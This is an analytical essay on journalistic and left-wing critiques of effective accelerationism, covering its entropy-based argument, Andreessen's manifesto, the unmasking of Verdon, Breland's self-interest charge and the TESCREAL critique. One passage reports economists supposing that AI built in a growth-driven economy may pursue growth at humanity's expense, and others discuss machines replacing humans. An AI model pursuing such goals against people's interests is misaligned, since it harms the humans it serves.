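# Journalistic and left-wing critiques of effective accelerationism (e/acc)

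## What effective accelerationism claims, and how it came to the attention of the press

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose adherents want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible without regulation. It began among pseudonymous engineers on Twitter (now X) in 2022. By the end of 2023, well-known investors had added "e/acc" to their profiles, the US commerce secretary had warned against the attitude behind it, and journalists were introducing it to their readers, often with alarm.

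The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement came to see advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction, and e/acc's founders chose their name to mock EA. Accelerationism is an older family of theories whose supporters want to intensify capitalism and technology to transform society. Its best-known proponent is the British philosopher Nick Land. The founders took the word "technocapital" from Land, meaning markets and technology seen as one self-propelling process. E/acc supporters call people who fear advanced AI "doomers" and people who would slow it down "decels".

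*Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, traces the movement to the first months of the Covid pandemic, when a handful of users began holding late-night audio discussions on Twitter. Many of them worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. They complained about timid employers and a public mood that made engineers ashamed of their work. One of them, "Based Beff Jezos", announced effective accelerationism in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. He said he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes.

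### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the doctrine its fullest early statement: a list of points, posted on 10 July, that starts from physics and arrives at politics. (Bayeslord is another founder, still pseudonymous.)

The physics is "dissipative adaptation", an idea that *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, traces to the physicist Jeremy England. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how widely energy and matter have spread over their possible arrangements, and free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. England builds on a result about systems out of equilibrium, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form reads

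P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially more likely than the same process running backwards. England conjectured that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, will tend to drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, because changes that dissipate a great deal seldom undo themselves. He offered this as a speculative account of how life could begin. Jezos and bayeslord turn it into a rule for everything: the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy. (The theorem itself compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another.)

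Living things are good at this conversion. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon gives the example of a human being, who produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass. Two organisms consume more than one, so on this view replication and evolution are special cases of the same principle. Intelligence is another, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead it to more resources much faster than evolution could.

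Jezos and bayeslord then extend the argument from organisms to institutions. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms", made of many people as a body is made of cells. Under capitalism, they argue, these meta-organisms compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

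They then cite a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to companies and technologies as well as animals, and argue that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variety. They also argue that regulators know too little, because society is a chaotic system, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and officials rely on crude models of what their interventions will do. They add that one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole structure. These last points are close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, and they don't depend on thermodynamics.

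*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* moves from description to prescription when it states that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation find and use free energy on ever grander scales. It gives no separate argument for why anyone should want what the universe favours. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 and which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. AI matters so much to the movement because its members expect greater intelligence to find and harness more energy. By the time he spoke to Fridman, Verdon had added the more ordinary moral argument that a larger civilisation can support more people, and that the living have a responsibility to those future people.

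The founders acknowledged that this reasoning gives the human body no special place. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compared attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun circles the earth. In response to the worry that unconscious machines might one day displace conscious beings, they asserted, without showing it, that such "zombies" would suffer a thermodynamic disadvantage. Verdon was milder in the interview. He thought it most likely that people would augment themselves with AI, while other AI systems with no tie to biology developed alongside them. Fridman raised the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that people keep running the AI systems that are useful to them, so the market domesticates AI much as earlier humans domesticated wolves. He declined to give a probability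 of catastrophe, saying the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it, though he also held that the laws of physics make a larger civilisation more likely.

### The policy

In practice, the doctrine means leaving AI to the market and preventing a few organizations from controlling it. Verdon wants open-source models, which anyone can download, study and change, to stay close behind the best private ones so that no company can dominate the technology. Fridman asked him about independent audits, compulsory spending on safety and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon said that companies would spend whatever reliability required, and that private auditors would emerge because customers would want them. He did not address liability. He worries most about an alliance of government and a few large firms with a monopoly on AI, and proposes a "separation of AI and state" to prevent it.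 He suspects the leading AI companies of encouraging fear of the technology so that regulation will shut out their rivals.

Journalists have often overstated this as a wish for no safety measures at all. According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord protested that the movement had nothing against work on aligning AI with human welfare and called "reliability engineering" valuable. The founders object to making safety measures compulsory and to letting fear guide decisions.

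### Coverage up to the OpenAI crisis

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, noticed e/acc at its launch and called its adherents "absolutely bonkers". The press mostly ignored it for a year, but in 2023 AI risk became news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May the heads of several leading laboratories signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Technologists who thought these warnings timid could now use e/acc as a label for their dissent. That spring the musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, warned e/acc's founders that they were frightening people and might bring about the regulation they opposed.

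Business Insider ran a piece on 28 July 2023 about Silicon Valley's "favorite obscure theory", and its headline mentioned the investor Marc Andreessen's endorsement. The Irish Times (2023) followed on 7 September, noting the e/acc tag on the profiles of Andreessen and of Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The theory had hardly changed since the previous summer, but it became a story because of who had taken it up. On 7 October The Information, a technology news site, published a feature by Margaux MacColl with a quotation as its headline, "It's a Cult". Gizmodo soon repeated the word "cult" with approval.

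Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October. Jones (2023) reported it for Fortune the same day in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, highlighting its vision of 50 billion people spread over several planets. The essay runs to about 5,200 words, much of it in short sentences that begin "We believe". Andreessen opens by complaining that the public is being lied to about technology. He argues that societies need growth and that technology is the only source of growth they can rely on. He also claims that markets find out what people need better than planners do, and that abundant intelligence and energy will reinforce each other until most goods cost very little. He closes with a list of enemies and a list of "patron saints", which includes Jezos and Bayeslord.

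Fortune (2023) called Andreessen's manifesto "effective-accelerationist" the day after it was published, and many later critics have treated it as the movement's creed. The manifesto is related to the movement's founding notes, but a criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the other. Andreessen argues mainly from economics and promises abundance for human beings, whereas the founding notes argue from entropy and present nonhuman minds as a future to welcome.

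On 17 November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In Fortune that weekend, Lichtenberg (2023) described a scene of accelerationists and doomers, with Andreessen commenting on Twitter in the e/acc style. Supporters of e/acc blamed effective altruism for OpenAI's near collapse. That December, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig, that Altman's return had given accelerationism a burst of momentum, and that the popular media had still told the public very little about it.

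### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 Forbes named Verdon as the man behind the Jezos account. Its reporter, Emily Baker-White, presented him as the leader of a movement sweeping Silicon Valley, and the magazine argued that naming him was in the public interest. Forbes had obtained a voice analysis from the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, which matched Jezos's voice to Verdon's. Verdon says the analysis compared his scientific talks with Jezos's appearances in Twitter discussions. He says the reporters also searched company filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, and that he then felt cornered and confirmed he was Jezos. He told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian", a remark that Studio Dirt repeated.

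Nobody disputed Forbes's identification of Verdon, only its right to publish it. Verdon told Fridman that he had wanted people to judge his ideas apart from his job and record, and that the companies he criticised would now know where to apply pressure. The angriest defence came a day after the article, in *Thot Police*, a reply by Mike Solana, founder of the technology publication Pirate Wires (2023). Solana argued that e/acc was not a movement but a funny meme in favour of technology, and that a man with an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers had too little power to justify exposure. He thought Forbes's real targets were Andreessen and Tan. He also accused Baker-White of hinting at racism by mentioning Land, and mocked her for consulting a "scholar of accelerationism" from the University of Chichester, where Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term "accelerationism", is a professor.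 Solana said that there was no such thing as a scholar of accelerationism and that Chichester was not a real school.

Solana's defence is hard to reconcile with Verdon's own, in which he said that executives at AI companies cared a great deal what his community thought of their decisions. If so, he had influence, and Forbes had a better case for naming him than Solana allowed. Such influence still may not justify exposing a pseudonymous writer, since people use pseudonyms partly to criticise powerful companies.

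The exposure did the movement little visible harm. Verdon began promoting his company, Extropic, which designs hardware for AI and had raised $14.1 million. Turing Church's newsletter post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* illustrates the mood among sympathisers. In it, a veteran of 1990s futurism says he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He liked Verdon's description of e/acc as a framework that others could "fork", meaning copy and alter, as programmers do with software.

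### Roose's profile

The New York Times published Kevin Roose's column about the movement on 10 December. *The Automation Race*, a syndicated version of the column, describes "Keep AI Open", a party in a three-storey San Francisco nightclub on the evening of 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI held a developer event nearby. Hundreds of people came, mostly young and mostly men, and danced to a set by Grimes. One banner read "Accelerate or Die". Another sign paired a diagram of a neural network with "Come and Take It", a slogan used by American gun owners.

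Roose had first come across e/acc about a year earlier and dismissed it as bored technology workers turning "warmed-over Ayn Rand into edgy memes". He came to see the movement as important when Andreessen began joining its audio discussions, Tan signalled support and Altman joked with Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me". He still found its ideas partly standard techno-libertarianism and partly borrowed from older Silicon Valley subcultures. He quoted Peter Park, an AI safety advocate, who called e/acc a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Verdon declined an interview. Officials in Washington were by then uneasy too, and that December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that "move fast and break things" was too dangerous a motto for AI.

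### Who the critics are

Solana attributed hostility toward men like Andreessen and Tan to the far left, but the published record is more mixed. Roose, MacColl and Baker-White wrote reported profiles, which are most useful as evidence of who belonged to the movement and what those people did, even if one disputes their characterizations.

The liberal columnist Ezra Klein, whom Fortune (2023) quoted at the end of December, wants faster growth himself and is a leading advocate of building more housing and clean energy. He complained that "reactionary futurism" is "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because its contempt for so much of society turns voters against growth. In the business press, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Andreessen had listed concepts such as "trust and safety" among his enemies, although his firm has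 a written code of ethics and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. On Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics, Munger's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) drew on the social critic Ivan Illich, who held that unlimited change destroys the shared memory a lawful community needs, which is as much a conservative argument as a radical one. Later, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argued against the movement on grounds of human dignity.

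Scholars have written less about e/acc than journalists have, and more slowly. Noys published *Malign Velocities*, a book against accelerationism, years before e/acc existed, and in 2025 he looked back on that earlier round of manifestos and anti-manifestos in the art and theory journal e-flux. Torres trained as a philosopher, but the Truthdig essay is a polemic for general readers.

The left's criticism of e/acc starts from capitalism. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from accelerationism's left wing, dismisses e/acc as neoliberal faith in markets under a new name. Ali Breland objected in the progressive magazine Mother Jones in early 2024 that societies already have the tools to reduce homelessness and the deaths of mothers and children, and need not wait for new forms of consciousness. He quoted Jezos's advice that charity is a waste and that people should "invest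 in inspiring startups instead".

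## The charge that e/acc justifies the interests of rich technologists

Breland (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, accused effective accelerationists of describing whatever makes money for investors and founders as a law of nature and a moral good. Mother Jones (2024) printed the essay in an issue about American oligarchs. Molly White made the same charge in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, her newsletter critical of the technology industry, though she thinks it is equally true of effective altruism.

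Breland claims that e/acc's arguments don't support its conclusions. He also suggests, more cautiously, that people hold the doctrine because they profit from it. He writes that it is "almost as if" e/acc's boosters care less about a coherent theory or the fate of humanity than about a moral justification for getting very rich.

These interests are easy to document. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in dozens of AI companies, and Tan's Y Combinator backed dozens in 2023 alone. The Free Press, an online news outlet, reported in a December 2023 profile of the movement that Tan had also invested in Verdon's start-up. That month, Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reported that Andreessen Horowitz would begin donating to members of Congress who shared its aims. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, called its partners "non-partisan, one-issue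 voters".

### From physics to morality

Breland finds two premises beneath e/acc and thinks them barely compatible: that the physical world tends inevitably toward growth, and that more minds are always better. From the premise about growth, the founders conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe". Breland calls this the naturalistic fallacy, by which he means inferring what people ought to do from what happens anyway. (G. E. Moore, who coined the term in 1903, had a narrower mistake in mind, that of defining "good" as some natural property. David Hume had pointed out the gap between "is" and "ought" in the eighteenth century.)

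The founders reason that nature favours the capture of more free energy, so people should help to capture it. The same reasoning would justify anything else that nature favours. If natural selection has disposed men to attack their sexual rivals, for example, then men should do so, and a court that punishes them would be obstructing nature. Breland argues more generally that people who give up moral judgement in favour of natural determinism can't condemn any disgusting behaviour to which biology disposes them. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things.

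A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that life and intelligence are good, so people should do what spreads them. Murder and untreated cancer then count against the goal. Verdon moved in this direction when he told Fridman that a larger civilisation can support more people. The repaired argument commits no fallacy, but it relies very little on thermodynamics. It depends on whether more life is better no matter how badly people live, and whether unregulated AI is a good way to get it.

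The founders' claim that acceleration is inevitable is also a problem. In their own summary, which The Free Press quotes, they tell people to stop fighting the will of the universe, since "You cannot stop the acceleration" and "You might as well embrace it". If that is true, regulators pose no threat and the movement has nothing to do. But if regulators can stop acceleration, it isn't inevitable, and the founders have to argue for it. They could say that physics only makes acceleration more likely, as the notes mostly do, but then a slower or more regulated path is also consistent with the physics.

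None of this weakens Andreessen's manifesto much, since it relies on economic arguments. He comes closer to the fallacy in podcast interviews, where he has called e/acc a "practical expression of how the world actually works".

### Remedies that already exist

Effective accelerationists expect greater intelligence to produce the resources that will make poverty and disease irrelevant. Breland replies that proven remedies for many such problems already exist and that the obstacle is political. If lawmakers, donors and voters won't pay for those remedies now, he argues, advice from a machine won't change their minds. He also sees little in history to suggest that the technology's owners would share its benefits fairly.

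Some of the best evidence for Breland's view comes from Asparouhova, who defends the movement. In The New Atlantis she recalls Patrick McConlogue, a New York programmer who in 2013 offered a homeless man named Leo a choice between $100 and an hour of programming lessons a day, with a laptop and three books. Leo chose the lessons, and together they built a ride-sharing app. Two years later Leo was still homeless and had stopped coding. Asparouhova considers this typical of the 2010s, when technologists applied software to every problem they saw, and she thinks the current generation has learned from it.

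*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026), by a group of economists and environmental scientists, makes the same argument about climate change. It says that countries already have the technology they need and that renewable energy costs less than fossil fuels, but that vested interests and misinformation stand in the way. Still, new technology can ease a political deadlock even when it can't end it. Solar power was far too expensive to replace coal until engineers spent decades making it cheap, and voters who refuse to pay for a costly remedy may accept a cheaper one. Public subsidies drove much of the fall in solar's price, so the market doesn't deserve all the credit. Breland notes that government money also produced the internet and GPS.

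Andreessen answers that "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic". His manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else, mostly as lower prices. If that is right, founders who get rich create even more wealth for other people. But Nordhaus estimated an average for the American economy over half a century, so the figure can't show that a given AI company does good, or that the gains reach people too poor to buy the product.

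Jezos goes further and prefers investment to charity because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". But corporations grow by selling to people who can pay, so choosing what to fund by its growth often misses what people need most, such as a clinic for a mother who has no money.

Some adherents do put money and effort into ordinary remedies. Tan supported the launch of GrowSF, a San Francisco political group whose plans include homeless shelters, subway tunnels and bike lanes. Chris Prucha, a founder of the software company Notion, told The Free Press that GrowSF was "the first physical manifestation" of e/acc. Breland's description of people waiting for machines to solve everything fits Jezos's remarks on charity reasonably well, but not these adherents.

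### Whether humans survive

Breland also complains that effective accelerationists have no long-term commitment to people. He quotes an early text in which Jezos and several co-authors hope to bring about a new stage in the evolution of consciousness that includes "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms" and minds made of silicon. Roose quoted part of the same passage, commented that most people want to keep the life-forms they already have, and then turned to Park's remark about replacing humanity. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg, writing a few days after Forbes named Verdon, found some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling". She singled out Verdon's "post-humanism" and the view that natural selection could let AI replace people as the dominant species.

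Critics outside the left agree. E/acc's adherents say they aim to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all intellectual tasks people can do. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that, for anyone who takes AGI seriously, this amounts to hastening "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines".

The founders' words support a weaker charge than this, which is that they offer no principle that would rule out human extinction, though they don't call for it. In the notes they compare machine minds to evolutionary "forks", and observe that human intelligence would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. A new species can arise without its ancestor dying out, so the comparison doesn't imply extinction. But most of those ancestral species are gone, and the founders don't mention that as a loss.

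In *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter calls it "horrifically disingenuous" to accuse accelerationists like Jezos of accepting a murderous AI. The commenter says Jezos doesn't expect that outcome and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That view implies he doesn't want a dead universe, but it doesn't protect human beings, since a galaxy full of conscious machines and empty of people could contain more consciousness than there is today. The commenter thinks the two sides actually disagree about whether markets will keep AI aligned with human interests, which is an empirical question and a more useful one to debate.

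Some technologists are indifferent to human survival. Breland retells a story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in which Musk warned Google co-founder Larry Page in 2013 that AI might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that this would be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist". Jezos has praised Page as possibly "the most e/acc-aligned tech founder". In a more recent interview, posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi on the Effective Altruism Forum, the journalist Jasmine Sun described someone who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in the future. Sun doesn't think this view is common in AI laboratories, but she says it makes progress on safety policy harder.

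It is hard to see how a successor species would serve the rich, who would die with everyone else. If the founders had only wanted a flattering excuse for making money, they would have done better to leave that idea out, as Andreessen largely did. Breland's answer is that e/acc is "outcome-neutral", with no measure of a better world, so its followers can approve of whatever future the industry produces. Verdon does have a measure, though, which is the energy a civilisation commands. But that measure does not account for who benefits, and a profitable company will rarely do badly by it.

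### The label as a signal

Breland suspects that many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles care little about the theory. In his account, the tag lets them show potential employers and investors that they are "vaguely transgressive" and understand the culture. Maxwell Foley, a contributor to a group newsletter called Harmless AI, told him that people in technology treat philosophical concepts "almost as toys" and use e/acc to network. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called the tag "pronouns for tech people". Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer and editor, told the same publication that the most enthusiastic adherents tie their identities to being "builders" or founders.

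These are observations by people close to the scene, and nobody cites a case in which the tag won someone a job or an investment. The signalling theory also doesn't fit the movement's beginnings well. A signal to employers works only if they know who is sending it, and the first adherents hid their names so that their employers would not find out. By his own account, Verdon left a well-paid job, sold his car, moved in with his parents and borrowed money to buy $100,000 worth of processors. Signalling better explains what happened in 2023, when well-known investors adopted the tag and copying them could be useful.

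Verdon says his wish to make heroes of engineers and builders came from friends who worked on powerful technologies and grew depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". This answer to the charge of greed sounds sincere, but it concedes part of what Breland alleges, because Verdon says he set out to create an ideology that would make a particular group of workers feel good about their work. He seems to have decided that they deserved to feel good before he worked out the physics behind the ideology.

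Asparouhova regards that as a virtue. She calls e/acc "an overdue corrective to years of doom and gloom" and borrows a distinction from the investor Peter Thiel. An "indefinite" optimist expects the future to be better without knowing how, while a "definite" optimist has a plan and works on it. She thinks the start-up boom of the 2010s was indefinite and that the backlash after the 2016 election left technologists ashamed. She sees e/acc as part of a wider return to concrete projects in energy, aerospace and biotechnology, though she admits that e/acc itself supplies no roadmap. In Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), an interview from the week of the inauguration, she added that e/acc was "not really a coherent ideology" and that the label had probably peaked in 2024, because confidence had spread through the whole industry. She said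 technologists saw government as a potential partner and now felt they had "a seat at the table".

If Asparouhova is right, few people joined e/acc because of its thermodynamic argument, so refuting that argument will not change many minds. But the mood she welcomes is pride within a wealthy industry that has just gained influence over the government, and that is close to what Breland criticized.

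### Is the market itself misaligned?

Leigh Phillips, a socialist science writer, used the vocabulary of AI safety to criticize e/acc in the Guardian in March 2025. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what people want. Phillips argued that the market is misaligned too, because companies make what is profitable, which only partly overlaps with what is useful. New antibiotics are a standard example. Doctors hold a new one in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so the company that developed it sells very little, and few companies try. Phillips also blamed the left for giving up its own techno-optimism. Someone who accepts his argument can still want rapid technological progress, with more public say over its direction.

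O'Neill and colleagues share his view of markets but not his enthusiasm for growth. They are less troubled by e/acc's faith in technology than by its faith in markets, which they compare to managing "21st century technology" with an eighteenth-century economic system. They argue that an AI that companies develop in an economy devoted to endless growth may learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They would cap the energy that data centres use, turn the main laboratories into not-for-profit bodies, and favour AI tools over systems that act on their own. They discuss e/acc in only two paragraphs and take its main arguments from Andreessen's manifesto, so they never engage with the founders' physics. They also give no evidence that a laboratory in an economy without growth would build safer AI. Their data analyses cover other matters, such as the pace of AI progress and the kinds of job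 that automation threatens.

Verdon defends markets, as he does open-source models, on the grounds that competition spreads power. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder who spoke to The Free Press, shares Verdon's suspicion of the largest firms and accused them of hiding behind AI safety to "keep a lot of start-up upstarts from competing". This complicates Breland's charge, because the rich do not all have the same interests. Light regulation helps start-ups and their investors, whereas an established company may gain from rules that only it can afford to follow.

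But competition doesn't solve Phillips's problem. A hundred competing drug companies have no more reason than one to develop an antibiotic that won't sell in large quantities. The founders write that under capitalism resources "typically" go to organisations that are useful to civilisation, but there are many exceptions, such as pollution.

Their claim that planners know too little to improve on the market is a better argument. O'Neill and colleagues reply that AGI might remove this obstacle by working out what people need and how to supply it with the fewest resources, leaving citizens to choose among the options by direct vote. On this view, the technology that e/acc's adherents expect from capitalism would make planning feasible. But companies would use AGI too, so the economy would become more complex as the planners' tools improved. Better information also wouldn't prevent the corruption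 at the top that the founders worry about.

### What AI executives write

If e/acc simply expressed the interests of rich technologists, most of them would probably express views like Andreessen's. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) offers a partial test. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 powerful people in AI, including chief executives and venture capital partners, and analysed 14 texts that seven of them published between 2017 and 2025. He uses "techno-supremacy" to mean excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

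He labelled individual sentences, for instance as promising a utopia, dismissing a concern or proposing a remedy other than technology. He then counted the labels per thousand words, gave the most important ones double weight, and added them up into a "pro" score and an "anti" score for each text. Two measures follow:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = min(pro, anti) / (pro + anti)

A text with a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance ranges from zero, for an entirely one-sided text, to one half.

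The texts typically leaned moderately toward techno-supremacy, but they varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided. A 2023 text by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, leaned heavily the other way, and one by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also leaned that way, but less strongly. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed more technology as the cure. Only Andreessen, in his manifesto, acknowledged no concerns. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

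The study bears on e/acc only indirectly. Pérez-Urbina mentions the movement in passing, as one of several expressions of techno-supremacy, and Andreessen is the only one of the seven authors who had adopted the label. The scores also measure rhetoric, so an executive earns points for techno-supremacy by refuting a mistaken fear with good evidence as well as by brushing off a sound objection. Still, Amodei and Suleyman also run large AI businesses, and they wrote very differently from Andreessen, so a financial stake in AI is not enough to make someone an accelerationist. Pérez-Urbina suspects that cautious optimism may protect the industry as well, by leaving it in charge of its own oversight. If so, the charge of serving the industry is not specific to e/acc.

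### Does motive matter?

Even if Breland is right about why people believe in e/acc, their beliefs could still be correct. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it, or why, is the genetic fallacy. For example, the argument that regulators know too little is no better or worse when Andreessen makes it than when a poor graduate student does.

White presses the charge without guessing at anyone's motives. In Citation Needed she asks where to find the billionaires who took up one of these philosophies and concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. She grants that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of what they earn. An investor who converts to e/acc can keep investing as before, because Jezos claims that investing in start-ups does more good than charity. Followers can mostly satisfy the doctrine by doing what already makes them money, though the movement's support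 for open-source AI is a partial exception, since it would cost the owners of closed models money. This explains why the doctrine might spread among investors whether or not it is true.

Motive also matters when people have to take a claim on trust. Verdon says that companies would spend whatever reliability requires even if no law made them. Outsiders can't check what a company will do under pressure from its rivals, and Verdon runs a company himself, so they have reason to discount his assurance. Effective accelerationists reason the same way when they accuse the big AI companies of spreading fear to shut out competitors. Anyone persuaded by that argument can't consistently dismiss Breland just for asking who profits.

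## The charge that e/acc belongs to the TESCREAL ideologies

White makes the same charge against effective altruism as against e/acc. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and group both movements under a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. In their view, accelerationists and doomers hold related ideologies despite their dispute, and the public has little reason to side with either.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym in 2023, in a draft of *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper that the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. Its letters stand for seven ideologies, roughly in order of appearance:

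- Transhumanism: people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- Extropianism: a libertarian transhumanism of the late 1980s, whose followers look to technology and free markets for limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will soon bring a "Singularity", after which change will be too fast for people to understand.
- Cosmism: humanity's posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. (Gebru and Torres mean a modern version, not the older Russian movement.)
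- Rationalism: a community around the web forum LessWrong whose members train themselves to reason better, and many of whom have concluded that AI matters most.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good.
- Longtermism: improving the far future is a key moral priority.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they studied texts by leading figures in the field, journalism about its funding, and histories of eugenics.

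Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged the "fit" to have children and tried to stop the "unfit" from doing so. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany modelled its own programme on California's. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements that individuals would choose for themselves and that would appear within a single generation. They count transhumanism as part of this wave.

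The biologist Julian Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, traces the history from Huxley to OpenAI. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later became the most influential philosopher of existential risk, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. He also backed the AI laboratory DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him following the institute's 2010 conference. In 2015 Thiel, Musk, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI.

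This common history is the first of four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The second is a shared eschatology in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Third, they find the prejudices of the first eugenicists throughout the bundle. They cite, among other evidence, 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a scoring system, tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism, that deducted points from candidates with average IQs. Fourth, they cite the bundle's influence in the technology industry, where billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it.

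Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that AGI could not be shown to be safe. Testers can check a translation program against sentences whose translations they know, but nobody could draw up adequate tests for a system meant to do any task at all. Meta, for example, advertised its Galactica model in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got authoritative-sounding nonsense out of it. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

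This recommendation doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also oppose AGI as the guiding aim of AI research, because they think a widespread emphasis on it makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals. Gebru and Torres overstate the difficulty of testing, however. Nobody can list every use of a general system, but testers can still find out whether it will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Their argument does weaken Verdon's case for leaving safety to customers and private auditors, because those groups would face the same endless list of uses as a government inspector.

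### A family dispute

In Truthdig in December 2023, Torres extended the idea to e/acc. Torres asked readers to picture a five-by-five-foot map of ideologies, with e/acc and EA about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet away. AI ethics deals with harms AI is already causing, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Torres added that e/acc's opponents are really longtermists rather than effective altruists in general, since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI.

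Torres finds two main differences between e/acc and longtermism. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero" (he later declined to give Fridman a figure), whereas many longtermists fear one and want governments to prevent it. Verdon also wants to maximise civilisation's energy use, while longtermists want to maximise whatever makes lives good.

Torres thinks the similarities matter more. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are well off, a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Verdon also wants a larger population spread among the stars, and both men regard technological stagnation as a grave danger. Toby Ord, another founder of EA, proposed adding a fourth level to the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that commands the energy of the whole universe. Verdon says e/acc adds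 "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, and his "technocapital singularity" adapts an idea from singularitarianism.

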